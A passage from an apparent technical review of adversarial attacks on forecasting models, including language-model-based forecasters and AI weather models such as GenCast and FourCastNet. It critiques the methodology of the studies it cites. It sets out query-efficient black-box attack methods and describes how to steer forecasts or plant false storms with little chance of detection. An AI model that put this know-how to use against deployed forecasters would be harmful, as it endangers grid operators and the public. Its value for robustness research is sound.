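| US births | 30.3 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

Under an untargeted attack, TimesFM's electricity forecasts were off by more than seven times the average consumption. An operator would notice such a forecast at once. Heinrich and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks in general are easy to notice, which is one reason to study attacks that keep the forecast within a plausible range.

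TimeMoE's low scores reflect a failed gradient search, since the query-only attack did more damage, but UniTS resisted both attacks. UniTS and TimesFM have similar clean errors on every dataset, so a small denominator can't explain why the relative increases under PGD were between 31 and about 500 times as large for TimesFM. This gap also counts against the simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Zhang and colleagues suggest after noting that the most accurate models were often the most vulnerable. They attribute UniTS's robustness to its training on several tasks at once, which is plausible, but they did not compare it with a version trained on a single task.

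Step-by-step prediction doesn't explain the ranking either. TimesFM and TimeMoE both predict step by step, yet TimesFM has the highest scores and TimeMoE has some of the lowest. UniTS and Moirai predict the whole horizon at once. The results also apply only to particular releases, such as the 200-million-parameter TimesFM, and vary with size even within one model family. The 500-million-parameter TimesFM was less vulnerable than the smaller one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the larger model's weaker forecasts on clean data.

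### How minimal the perturbations were

The budgets in the same study were not minimal, although its abstract says that "even minimal perturbations" can change forecasts significantly. Scaling the budgets by the variance of the window makes sense only if the researchers first rescaled the data, and the step size suggests that they did. Without rescaling, 300 steps of 0.05 could change a reading by at most 15 births, which could hardly raise TimesFM's error 30-fold in a country with about 10,000 births a day. If the rescaled windows had a variance near 1, the budgets ranged from a quarter of a standard deviation to a whole one.

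An attacker who can change every reading by one standard deviation can nearly erase a daily cycle. A smooth wave with a standard deviation of 1 has peaks of 1.41, so pulling each reading towards the average by up to 1 leaves peaks of 0.41 with a flat line in between. Any forecaster that learns the cycle from its window would then predict badly, even if it processed its input correctly. Even the smallest budget in the study exceeds the 0.15 standard deviations in the wind-power experiment.

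The study doesn't include a noise test, which would have shown how much of the damage came simply from the size of the changes. If the model is nearly linear, changing all 128 readings with random signs displaces the forecasts at least 9% as far as the attack does. The attack typically displaced TimesFM's forecasts by at least 31 times the clean error, so random signs would displace them by nearly three times the clean error and more than double the total error. If noise had a much smaller effect in a test, TimesFM's extreme scores would have to come from strongly nonlinear behaviour that the attack triggered and noise did not.

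### Steering a pretrained forecast

Zhang and colleagues also tried to move the forecasts to chosen targets. When the target changed the whole forecast, by flipping it, rescaling it or adding a trend, PGD reduced the distance to the target by 58% to 80% for TimesFM and by 32% to 64% for Moirai. Targets that changed only a quarter or half of the forecast were harder to reach, and PGD reduced the distance by 27% to 47% for TimesFM and by at most 19% for Moirai.

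When attacks targeted only part of the forecast, they pushed the forecasts of UniTS and TimeMoE away from the target. In the worst case, UniTS's forecast ended up about seven times as far from the target as before the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that forecasters smooth over their context, so an attacker can't change one stretch without disturbing the rest. This may explain why partial targets are hard to reach, but not why the attack increased the distance, since the attacker could have left the input unchanged.

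A negative score therefore means that the search returned a bad perturbation, not that the model resisted a good one. PGD with a fixed step size can repeatedly overshoot its target and may stop on a poor perturbation. Keeping the best perturbation found, with the clean input as the first candidate, would prevent negative scores if the search and the score used the same error measure. The same correction should apply to the reported finding that larger budgets sometimes left forecasts farther from the target. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the budget grows.

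### Recent readings and longer windows

To find the most sensitive readings, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the attack's loss and marked the 25 positions in each window where it was largest. Across datasets with different sampling rates, these positions clustered near the end of the window, just before the forecast begins. Moirai had additional sensitive positions that recurred across datasets, possibly because it groups neighbouring readings into patches before processing them.

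Longer windows made the clean forecasts more accurate but increased the damage from attacks. When the attacker could change half the readings, extending the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. However, the attacker could then change 256 readings instead of 64. In a linear model whose altered readings all have equal weights, this fourfold increase alone would quadruple the shift in the forecast. Keeping the number of altered readings at 64 would separate the effect of the longer window from that of the larger attack.

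*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* reports the opposite trend. SegRNN's error under attack fell as the window grew from 48 to 120 readings. The researchers suggest that a longer history makes forecasts more stable, but they measured total error, which would also fall if the clean forecasts had improved. The one-value rule may also have contributed, since each false value must be used in up to 120 windows instead of 48. The two results are compatible, and neither isolates the effect of window length.

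Zhang and colleagues used windows of 128 readings for short forecasts and 256 for longer ones, so the lower RED scores at longer horizons may partly reflect the change of window. Moirai was the exception and became much more vulnerable at longer horizons.

### Faults with a structure

Many real errors are neither independent noise nor the work of an attacker. A stuck sensor, for instance, produces a run of related errors. *TS-Fault* tests 21 forecasters on six datasets with four kinds of structured fault:

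- a shock that appears in the record with distorted timing
- a shock that breaks the usual relationship between variables
- missing readings concentrated around a change in the system's behaviour
- a sensor failure that spreads to other variables

Each fault has five levels of difficulty. It alters only the input, and the benchmark always scores the forecast against the true future values.

The benchmark scores each stretch of the input by how clearly the series changes its behaviour there, how close the stretch is to a peak or trough of the main cycle, how much it fluctuates, and how far a reference model's forecast moves when the stretch is hidden. It then places the fault in one of the highest-scoring stretches. Like a directed attack, this method uses some information about what forecasters rely on, but it does not search for the values that maximise the error. In this respect the faults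 resemble random signs on the most sensitive readings.

Models with better clean accuracy were generally less robust to these faults. Pretrained forecasters were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile, and the model with the second-lowest clean error became the worst performer under faults. Their low clean errors inflate the benchmark's robustness ratios, which could explain part of this pattern. This inflation is a less likely explanation for the fall from second place to last if the models are ranked by error rather than by ratio.

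Faults that corrupted only the recorded observations left the ranking of models largely unchanged, but faults that altered the process generating the data reshuffled it and caused every catastrophic failure. A utility that chose its forecaster by accuracy on clean data and a test with mild noise could therefore pick one of the models most likely to fail when its sensors break down in a related way.

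These results can't yet show how much of the damage comes from the faults' structure. *TS-Fault* defines difficulty through quantities such as shock size and the strength of links between variables, with no common norm, so a fault has no obvious noise baseline of equal size. For faults that change values without deleting them, shuffling the changes in time within the affected stretch could produce such a baseline. It would have the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms as the fault and affect the same readings, but it would lose the fault's shape.

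## Attacks that see only the model's outputs

Some commercial forecasters, such as TimeGPT, run only on their owner's servers. Customers submit a series and receive a forecast, but they can't see the model's parameters or compute its gradients, so an attacker has to learn about the model by querying it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks on classifiers are generally stronger when the attacker sees numerical scores instead of only the chosen label. Attackers of forecasters have this advantage because forecasters always return numbers.

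### One reading at a time

The simplest method changes one reading slightly, queries the model again and divides the change in the loss by the change in the reading. *Zeroth-order optimisation* (ZOO), which Pin-Yu Chen and others introduced for image classifiers in 2017, estimates a gradient this way and then takes steps along it. If $u_i$ is 1 at reading $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and μ is a small number, the derivative is approximately

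$$\frac{L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x)}{\mu}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}$$

With 96 inputs, the one-sided version on the left takes 97 queries per gradient, one for the clean input and one for each reading. The two-sided version takes 192 but is more accurate if the loss is curved. Ten steps with two-sided differences therefore take 1,920 queries.

Each query returns the whole forecast, so the same 97 queries also give an estimate of the full Jacobian. An attacker could measure how each reading affects the load forecast for all 24 hours, then choose which hours to attack without querying again. The estimate is accurate only near the clean input.

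*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses two-sided differences to attack load forecasters that help operators restore power after a blackout. At each step, the attack estimates the derivative for every weather input and changes only the few inputs with the largest derivatives. Changing so few inputs makes the tampering harder to notice, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the attacker must estimate every derivative to find the largest. A day of hourly values for four weather variables would need 192 queries per step. In the paper's simulations, these changes substantially increased forecast errors and made some stages of the restoration plan infeasible.

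ZOO was the weakest of the three attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on pretrained forecasters, behind PGD and SimBA. Their limit of 500 queries may explain this. Even with the one-sided differences in their printed formula (which divides them by 2μ, halving the estimate without changing its sign), 500 queries allow only three steps when the attacker can change all 128 readings. With a step size of 0.05, three steps can move a reading by at most 0.15, which would make PGD look weak too, since the budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.

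The first of those steps is also partly wasted if the reference is the clean forecast. Raising any single reading moves the forecast away from its clean value, so every one-sided difference is positive regardless of the signs of the model's weights, and ZOO begins by raising every reading.

### Every reading at once

Measuring inputs one at a time becomes expensive when there are many of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks models that read text from document images, instead changes every pixel at once along several random directions. Suppose each direction $s_k$ is a pattern of random signs. The attacker measures how much the loss differs between $x+\mu s_k$ and $x-\mu s_k$, multiplies $s_k$ by that difference and averages the results:

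$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\mu s_k)-L(x-\mu s_k)}{2\mu}\,s_k$$

Each difference mixes the effects of all the inputs. Averaging separates them because the contributions of the other inputs have random signs and gradually cancel. The estimate takes $2q$ queries regardless of the number of inputs, and it improves as $q$ grows.

This method is especially useful against a forecaster that samples at random. In the earlier example, which averages 100 sample paths, two runs on the same input typically differ by 14 MW, and an attacker who can only send queries usually can't fix the random draws. If the forecaster behaves on average like the model that averages 96 readings, moving one reading from 40 MW below its true value to 40 MW above it raises the forecast by only 0.8 MW. Measuring the effect of all 96 readings one at a time, with the random error in each measurement reduced to 0.8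 MW, would take about 55,000 queries. With random directions, the attacker needs only about 770 for the same accuracy, because every query carries information about every reading.

### Keeping the changes that work

The *simple black-box attack* (SimBA), which Guo and others published in 2019, works through a fixed list of directions, such as "raise reading 40 by α", without estimating a gradient. If the change increases the loss, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it tries the opposite change, and if that fails too, it leaves the reading unchanged. Each direction takes one or two queries, so a single pass through 96 readings takes 97 to 193 queries, including one for the clean input.

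For a linear model with one output, a pass of SimBA with steps of size ε finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, provided no step moves the forecast across the reference. SimBA also needs no derivatives, which is why it worked on the pretrained forecasters that round their inputs.

A direction can also change many readings at once. Zhang and colleagues tried smooth waves and *wavelets*, which are short bursts at different times and frequencies, and wavelets did the most damage. The right list of directions can save many queries. For example, a direction that raises every reading equally completes the attack in one step against the model that averages the window. But the attacker has to guess in advance which shapes the model responds to.

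### Attacking a substitute

Computing the perturbation on a substitute model needs no queries, but the evidence that this works against forecasters is mixed. Besides the earlier success with load forecasts, *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* reports that Mode and Hoque found FGSM and BIM perturbations transferred between convolutional and recurrent forecasters. But the paper's own perturbations, computed for TimesNet, hardly affected three other forecasters.

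For linear models, the perturbation's effect depends on how many of the substitute's weights have the same signs as the target's. If all the weights are equally large and 75% of the signs agree, the perturbation causes half the worst possible shift. With 60% agreement it causes a fifth of the worst possible shift, which for 96 inputs is only about twice the typical shift from random signs. With 50% agreement, it is no more effective than random noise.

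The following table compares these methods on the model that averages 96 readings, with changes of up to 40 MW per reading. It assumes that the model always returns the same forecast for the same readings.

| Method | Queries | Average shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute with 75% of signs correct | 0 | 20 MW |
| 1 random direction | 2 | 3 MW |
| 10 random directions | 20 | 10 MW |
| 10 readings measured singly, only those changed | 20 | 4 MW |
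| 96 random directions | 192 | 27 MW |
| 96 readings measured singly | 192 | 40 MW |
| SimBA, one pass | 97–193 | 40 MW |

With few queries, random directions work better than measuring single readings. When the attacker has enough queries to measure every reading, doing so works better, because random directions still leave some of the signs wrong.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, train a small convolutional network to imitate an attack rather than the forecaster. The attack, nVITA, relies only on queries to the forecaster and changes a few values in each window. It chooses the changes by *differential evolution*, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate perturbations and keeps the better ones, and it may take thousands of iterations. The network learns from nVITA's examples which readings to change and by how much, so it can attack new windows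 without further queries. Xiao and colleagues report damage comparable to nVITA's and some transfer to other forecasters.

The number of queries the network saves depends on how often the attacker uses it. If nVITA takes 1,000 queries per window and the network learns from 100 windows, the attacker has made 100,000 queries before the first attack that needs none.

### Two queries against language-model forecasters

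The attack by Liu and colleagues, *Directional Gradient Approximation* (DGA), needs only two queries per window. They tested it on TimeGPT, Time-LLM and LLMTime. Time-LLM adapts a language model to forecasting, while LLMTime writes the readings as text and has a language model continue the sequence. They ran LLMTime with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Mistral. For comparison, they used iTransformer and TimesNet, two forecasters that don't use a language model.

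Each forecaster read 96 steps and predicted the next 48. The five datasets covered electricity transformers (ETTh1 and ETTh2), exchange rates, Istanbul traffic and weather. The perturbation was 2% of the dataset's mean, and the baseline was Gaussian noise of what the study calls the same intensity. The mean squared errors in three of the 40 combinations show how much the results varied:

| Forecaster and data | Clean | Noise | DGA |
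|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, ETTh1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |

On traffic data, noise raised GPT-4's error by 10% and DGA raised it by 76%. On ETTh1, neither had much effect on TimeGPT. DGA gave a higher squared error than noise in 34 of the 40 combinations, the same in 2 and a lower one in 4. The mean absolute error was higher with DGA in 37 combinations and lower in 3.

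Liu and colleagues write that their attack, DGA, was much more harmful than noise and significantly degraded forecasts on all the datasets. The counts support the claim that DGA usually did more damage than noise, but it did much more damage in only some combinations. The study reports no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests. The 38 untied results aren't independent, because the same forecasters and datasets recur. If they were independent coin flips, a split at least this favourable to DGA would have a probability of about one in three million. Even a reliable difference could come from the size of the perturbations instead of their direction.

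### What the DGA formula computes

DGA first draws a target sequence $\mathcal{Y}$ of Gaussian noise, which the attacker wants the forecast to resemble. It also draws a small random change θ to the input. After one query with θ and one without, it computes

$$g=\frac{L\big(\mathcal{Y}-f(x+\theta)\big)-L\big(\mathcal{Y}-f(x)\big)}{\theta},\qquad x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

The numerator is a single number, the change in the forecast's distance from the target. The formula divides it by each entry of θ and keeps only the signs, so unless the distance stays the same, the result is either the signs of θ or their opposites. For example, if θ is (0.01, −0.02, 0.04) and the distance rises by 1, then $g$ is (100, −50, 25) and its signs are (+, −, +), the same as those of θ. If the distance falls by 1, the signs are (−, +, −).

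DGA's perturbation is either a random sign pattern or its opposite, and the queries only determine which. Liu and colleagues don't describe it this way, but it follows from their formula. Their published Python function does the same calculation. It adds up the absolute distances over the forecast, subtracts one total from the other, divides the difference by the random vector and takes the signs.

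An attacker can estimate a gradient by dividing by a random vector and averaging many such estimates, as the OCR attack does with random directions. A single estimate contains almost no information about individual readings. For 96 equally important readings, about 54% of its signs are correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula and the code also add the signs of $g$, although the stated aim is to reduce the distance to the target. In the example, θ increased the distance, and the attack repeats θ's signs at full strength. If θ had reduced the distance, the attack would use the opposite signs. In both cases, the attack pushes the forecast away from the target. Moving the forecast towards the target would require subtracting the signs of $g$.

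Even the choice between the two patterns is unreliable. In the code, the trial changes each reading by a random amount between −ε/2 and ε/2, while the final change is always ε or −ε, so the two weight the readings differently. For a linear model with many inputs, the trial picks the wrong pattern about one time in six. Random sampling inside the forecaster would make errors more frequent, and if the sampling variation is much larger than the trial's effect, the choice would be wrong about half the time.

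### How large a gap to expect

Reversing every sign in a perturbation reverses the shift in a linear model's forecast but doesn't change its size. DGA should therefore move forecasts about as far as random signs do, and any extra damage must come from the direction of the shift. In the semi-random theorem's terms, the attacker controls a single random direction.

Suppose a forecast has a clean error of 1, and random signs shift it by a root-mean-square 0.1. Noise raises the squared error to 1.01. If DGA always chose the pattern that moves the forecast away from the truth, the squared error would average 1.17. A full gradient attack could raise it to 3.9 if all 96 readings mattered equally. DGA's average would probably be below 1.17, because it compares the forecast with a random target and has no access to the true values.

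By this reasoning the gap should be modest, but it is larger for GPT-4 on traffic and TimeGPT on exchange rates. GPT-4's clean RMSE on traffic was √0.805, or 0.897. Noise added 0.078 to the squared error, so it probably displaced the forecasts by about √0.078, or 0.279. If DGA had displaced them equally far, and always directly away from the truth, the squared error could have reached at most (0.897 + 0.279)², or 1.38, but the reported value is 1.417. For TimeGPT on exchange rates, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.60, and the reported value is 0.578. An attack that doesn't know the true values is very unlikely to come this close to the maximum, let alone exceed it.

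Something else probably contributed, and the simplest candidate is a difference in size between the noise and the attack. If "the same intensity" meant that both had the same largest entry, the noise had a much smaller Euclidean length. With 96 readings, noise as long as the attack would have done nearly seven times as much second-order damage. The squared error would then have been about 1.34 on traffic and 0.75 on exchange rates, without any choice of direction. This is close to the reported result for traffic but well above the one for exchange rates, so a smaller mismatch in size could explain the exchange rates. Run-to-run variation in the forecasts could also have contributed, as could a nonlinear response, since a language model processes the numbers as text and its output may change abruptly when digits change.

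A simple control that applied full-size random sign patterns several times per window, without querying the model, would help to separate these explanations. If the random patterns did as much damage as DGA, its queries would have contributed nothing.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet, whose errors rose much less. If DGA's perturbations are close to random signs, this comparison mainly measures sensitivity to noise. The earlier FGSM results on road-traffic data showed that TimesNet is not robust to gradient attacks, although that experiment allowed larger changes.

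### Changing fewer readings

In *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, Liu and Jiang limit the attack to a small share of the readings. They treat choosing the readings as an optimisation problem and solve it with *subspace pursuit*, a method that looks for a small set of inputs that can produce a desired effect. They report that changing 10% of the input significantly degraded the forecasts of TimeGPT, Time-LLM and the four versions of LLMTime.

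If all 96 readings mattered equally, raising or lowering ten of them at random by a fixed amount would move a forecast only about a third as far as doing the same to all of them. A strong effect from ten readings would therefore suggest that the method finds influential ones, provided each change is no larger than before. The two noise baselines described earlier, one on the same readings and one on randomly chosen ones, would test this.

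## Weather models, where the two kinds of perturbation are both in use

Weather centres perturb their own input data every day. Some perturbations are random and imitate measurement error, and others are directed, chosen because they grow quickly. Meteorologists have studied for decades how errors grow in the atmosphere, so they can ask whether a model's strong reaction to a small change is wrong.

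### Why forecasters perturb the starting state

A weather model starts from the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure of the whole atmosphere. Nobody can measure all of this, so weather centres use *data assimilation*, which combines the latest observations with a short forecast from the previous state and weights each by its expected error. The result, called the *analysis*, still contains errors, and they grow as the forecast runs. A centre runs an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to find out how much these errors matter on a given day. If the forecasts stay close together, they are probably reliable.

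The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a 50-member ensemble. The centre obtains random perturbations by repeating the data assimilation with altered observations and an altered short forecast. Unlike independent noise at each grid point, these perturbations have roughly the size and spatial structure of real analysis errors.

Fifty random draws are very few for a state with millions of values. They almost never point along the few directions in which errors grow fastest, so an ensemble built only from random perturbations could understate the forecast's uncertainty. ECMWF's operational ensemble therefore also includes directed perturbations. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* (2014) describes an older method, between random and directed perturbation, in which forecasters add an arbitrary perturbation, let it evolve in the model, shrink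 it back to its original size and repeat. The resulting *bred vectors* are the perturbations that have just grown fastest, which may not be the ones that will grow fastest next.

### The fastest-growing change

ECMWF's directed perturbations are *singular vectors*, the starting changes that grow most over a set period if the model responds linearly. They are the top singular vectors of the forecast's Jacobian, which power iteration can find. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, explain that the linear assumption holds only for short forecasts and small perturbations. In 2003 Mu and others proposed a version without it, the *conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation* (CNOP). If $f$ is the model, run forward to the chosen time, and $x$ is the analysis, the CNOP solves

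$$\max_{\delta}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_{D_1}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{D_2}\le\varepsilon$$

$D_2$ is the region where the starting state may change, and $D_1$ is the region where the forecast change is measured. This is the same maximisation as an untargeted adversarial attack that uses the clean forecast as its reference. The gradient is therefore zero at the unperturbed state, so Pu and colleagues use the usual fix of starting from a random perturbation.

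The choice of norm is where the meteorologists differ most from researchers on adversarial attacks. A state contains winds in metres per second and temperatures in degrees, which nobody can sensibly add together. Pu and colleagues measure both the perturbation and its effect by *total dry energy*, which is based on

$$\frac12\Big(u^2+v^2+\frac{c_p}{T_r}T^2\Big)$$

plus a term for surface pressure. In this formula $u$, $v$ and $T$ are the changes in the two wind components and the temperature, $c_p$ is the heat capacity of air and $T_r$ is a reference temperature of 270 kelvins. With their constants, a change of 1 °C counts as much as a change of 1.9 metres per second in the wind.

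Computing these perturbations for a physics-based model requires an *adjoint model*, a separate program that carries gradients backwards through the forecast and takes a lot of work to develop. An AI weather model does not need one, because the software used to train it computes gradients automatically and can also compute the gradient of a forecast with respect to the starting state. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) uses such gradients to find a set of CNOPs for tropical cyclone ensembles. The first CNOP grows the most, and each later one grows the most among perturbations at right angles to those already found.

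### Directed and random changes to typhoon forecasts

Pu and colleagues computed CNOPs for 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023 with the AI model FuXi. They searched for the changes to winds and temperatures across most of the western North Pacific that would most alter the forecast five days later within a 10° by 10° square around the typhoon. They limited the size of the changes to 0.4 m²/s², close to estimates of the error in a real analysis. If this limit is an average over the region, it allows a wind change of about 0.9 metres per second or a temperature change of about 0.5 °C everywhere, or larger changes in a smaller area.

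For Typhoon Chanthu, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) changed the five-day forecast more than Gaussian noise scaled to the same size, mixtures of the CNOP and noise, or the errors of an earlier 36-hour forecast. It moved the predicted storm by more than 1,400 km, although the unperturbed forecast stayed within 100 km of the observed track throughout. The CNOP also had a larger effect than the random and mixed perturbations at every size and forecast length tested for this storm.

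Part of the CNOP's advantage over noise came from its spatial scale. The search filtered features smaller than about 200 km out of the gradient, while the noise was independent at each point of a grid with a spacing of about 25 km. Only about 5% of such noise has a scale above 200 km. Noise of the same total size confined to those larger scales would have been about 4.5 times as strong there, and might have changed the forecast considerably more. The earlier forecast errors have large-scale structure, yet they changed the forecast less than the CNOP did. This comparison is less exact, because the common scaling applied only to the other three types of perturbation.

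The response was clearly nonlinear. Energy depends on the square of the changes, so raising the energy limit from 0.1 to 0.4 doubles the typical change in wind or temperature, but the shift in Chanthu's position more than tripled, from less than 400 km to more than 1,400 km. Raising the limit to 0.8 added only about 200 km. The best perturbation also changed shape. At 0.1 it stayed mostly within 600 km of the storm, and at 0.8 it extended to the westerly winds over western China. A singular vector has the same shape whatever its size, so it would not show this change.

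Pu and colleagues then added the same perturbations to the starting state of WRF, a physics-based model they had not used to find them. The CNOP again changed Chanthu's forecast more than the other perturbations did, and the predicted storm again moved by more than 1,400 km. The CNOP grew slightly less than it had in FuXi, as one would expect, since it was designed for FuXi.

Earlier work suggested the same. According to Pu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Qin and others computed CNOPs for El Niño in AI models and found that they also grew in numerical models, although it used average climate states rather than particular events. In 2025 Li and others used FuXi's CNOPs to decide where to take extra observations around typhoons, and the 24-hour track forecasts improved considerably. If the gradients had reflected only quirks of FuXi, observations in those places should have helped much less.

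### False and hidden storms in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) carried out a targeted attack on GenCast, Google's ensemble weather model. They assumed a white-box attacker, which is realistic because the parameters of many leading AI weather models are public. The attacker tries to create a false extreme event at a chosen place in the forecast or to hide a real one.

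GenCast is a *diffusion model*. To predict the next 12 hours, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by the two most recent weather states. It then uses its own prediction as an input for the next 12 hours. A two-day forecast takes four rounds, or 160 denoising steps, and computing a gradient through all of them would take too much memory and time. Earlier attacks on diffusion models used the gradient through a single denoising step at a randomly chosen noise level. That gradient is unreliable because a step can change much more at a high noise level than at a low one, where it can change only fine details.

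Imgrund and colleagues instead use a shortened forecast with a few denoising steps, chosen to cover both high and low noise levels. In their experiments, it had two steps per round, eight in all. Each of the 50 search iterations draws new random noise, so the perturbation has to work for many possible forecasts. They run the final test on the full model. When they replaced the shortened forecast with the single-step version, the attack kept 72% of its effect on temperature, 59% on wind and 34% on precipitation.

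One attack targeted forecasts for 100 randomly chosen large cities on dates in 2022 by altering the data from two days earlier. On average, a "noise increase" of about 0.08% was enough to push the predicted wind or temperature past a threshold for extreme weather, and less than 0.05% was enough for precipitation. At the largest noise increase, 0.25%, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour precipitation by 221 mm. In three historical cases, it removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) and the heat wave of 2006 from the forecast for the target region, and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

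### What 0.1% means

According to the study's abstract, the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements". In the experiments, this percentage limits the strength of the perturbation, not the number of values altered, and the perturbation can alter every grid point. The researchers compare its strength with the natural error in the data, but the comparison can be read in two ways. The perturbation's standard deviation could be 0.08% of the natural error's, or the perturbation could raise the total standard deviation by 0.08%. In the second case, the perturbation would have about 4% of the natural error's standard deviation, because the variances of independent errors add and $\sqrt{1.0008^2-1}\approx0.04$.

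The second reading fits the detection results better. Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a statistical test would detect the extra variance if the defender knew the natural variance exactly. A rival attack on temperature forecasts needed a budget below 0.25% on average, and the test would detect it 46% of the time. A weather state has about 5 million values, so its measured variance fluctuates by about 0.06% by chance. Under the first reading, a budget of 0.25% would add only 0.0006% to the variance, and the test could hardly ever detect it.

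The detection rates for their own attack were 3.1% for wind, 3.0% for temperature and 0.2% for precipitation. These rates depend on the test's false-alarm rate. A test for extra variance flags altered data at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.2% means the false-alarm rate was at most 0.2%. A defender who accepted false alarms on 5% of days would detect at least 5% of the attacks, and probably more.

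The limit also applies to each variable over the whole globe, not to each place. At the largest budget, the perturbation averages about 7% of the natural standard deviation over 65,160 grid points. Dividing the same budget evenly among 100 points near the target would allow changes of 1.8 natural standard deviations at each. A perturbation concentrated in this way could be unusual locally but hardly change the global variance, so a test of the variance in each region would be more likely to find it than a global test.

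### The missing noise test

Imgrund and colleagues compare their attack with two other gradient attacks but not with random noise. A rough calculation suggests that noise of the same size would typically shift the temperature by 0.1 °C or less, compared with 24.6 °C for the attack, if GenCast responds linearly and the attack is close to the best possible. Each variable has 65,160 values per state and its own budget, so if the response is linear, a directed change should shift a single output at least 255 times as far as noise of the same size.

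Ordinary forecasting is an informal test of whether the size of the perturbation explains the false storms. The natural errors in every analysis are about 14 times as large as the perturbation at the largest budget, yet GenCast makes accurate forecasts from this data and does not routinely predict false hurricanes. The false storms must therefore result from the perturbation's direction, not its size. A proper noise test would still be useful and would take much less compute than the attack.

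An attacker would still face practical obstacles. The experiments altered the finished analysis, but someone who controlled a satellite could alter only its observations, which data assimilation would then combine with many others. New forecasts also replace old ones every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep tampering until someone acted on an altered forecast. The attack would be much harder without access to the model's parameters. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries to a system that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

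### FourCastNet and the ensemble mean

A second study, *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025), indirectly compares adversarial perturbations with noise. Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 weather variables in six-hour steps. For the effect of noise, they cite FourCastNet's developers, who added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.3 to the starting state and found that the mean of the resulting ensemble stayed close to the unperturbed forecast. Arif and colleagues conclude that the model is insensitive to small random changes.

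A steady ensemble mean doesn't show that random noise has little effect on a forecast. In a linear model, random shifts in opposite directions cancel in the mean, however large they are. If noise typically moves each member's temperature forecast by 3 °C, the mean of 50 members will typically move by only 3/√50, or 0.4 °C. Forecasters want the members to differ when the weather is uncertain, so an ensemble that is working properly can have a steady mean and a wide spread. The typical distance between each member and the unperturbed forecast would measure the effect of noise directly.

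The first attack in the study searched for a starting state, with no limit on the size of the change, that would make the 24-hour forecast resemble a target, the weather predicted for 120 hours ahead. The altered forecast ended up closer to this target than to the true weather at 24 hours. This shows only that the forecast depends on its input, because a perfect model would fail the same test. If an attacker replaces the starting state with the weather of four days later, an accurate 24-hour forecast will show the weather of five days later, which is the target.

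Arif and colleagues recognise that a meteorologist would notice such large changes, so they developed a restricted attack called WAAPO. It alters only the temperature two metres above the ground, either everywhere or only over South America, with penalties for abrupt or unrealistic values. It still moved the global temperature forecast close to the target. The South American version changed the forecast there but didn't match the target, perhaps because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas.

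They report that the global perturbation had 0.565 times the length of the Gaussian noise, and the regional one 0.105 times. These ratios make the attack look smaller than noise, but the noise covers all 20 variables and the attack covers one. The comparison changes when it includes only the values that the attack could alter:

| Attack on temperature | Length ÷ noise on all 20 variables | Length ÷ noise on the same values |
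|---|---|---|
| Whole globe | 0.565 | 2.5 |
| South America | 0.105 | 2.0 |

The attack therefore changed each temperature by at least twice as much as the noise did. The typical change in the global version was about 0.76 on the scale where the noise was 0.3. If the unit is the standard deviation of temperature over the whole planet, which includes the contrast between the tropics and the poles, a change of 0.76 could be more than 10 °C. A model given much warmer temperatures for today is roughly right to predict a much warmer tomorrow.

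The study shows that an attacker can steer FourCastNet's temperature forecasts by perturbing a single variable. The noise was weaker at each point and covered all 20 variables, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the direction of the perturbation.

### Random errors that hardly grow

In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow fast, spreading through thunderstorms within hours, reaching larger weather systems over the following days, and affecting even the largest patterns after about two weeks. Making the initial errors smaller extends the forecast very little, because smaller errors grow even faster. Meteorologists call this limit on prediction the *butterfly effect*.

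Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether an AI model called Pangu-Weather has this property. They compared it with ICON, a physics-based model, using five forecasts that started from slightly different states. In one experiment the differences had the size of today's analysis errors, and in another they were a thousand times smaller. They measured growth by the variance of the wind across the forecasts. Taking square roots gives the approximate growth in the typical wind difference over three days:

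| Model | Errors of today's size | Errors a thousand times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | 2.1-fold | roughly 500-fold |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold |

At today's error levels, the two models largely agree, except that Pangu-Weather's spread drops during the first day. For tiny errors, they disagree completely. Pangu-Weather's response is almost proportional to the size of the error, so ever-better observations would seem to extend the useful forecast without limit.

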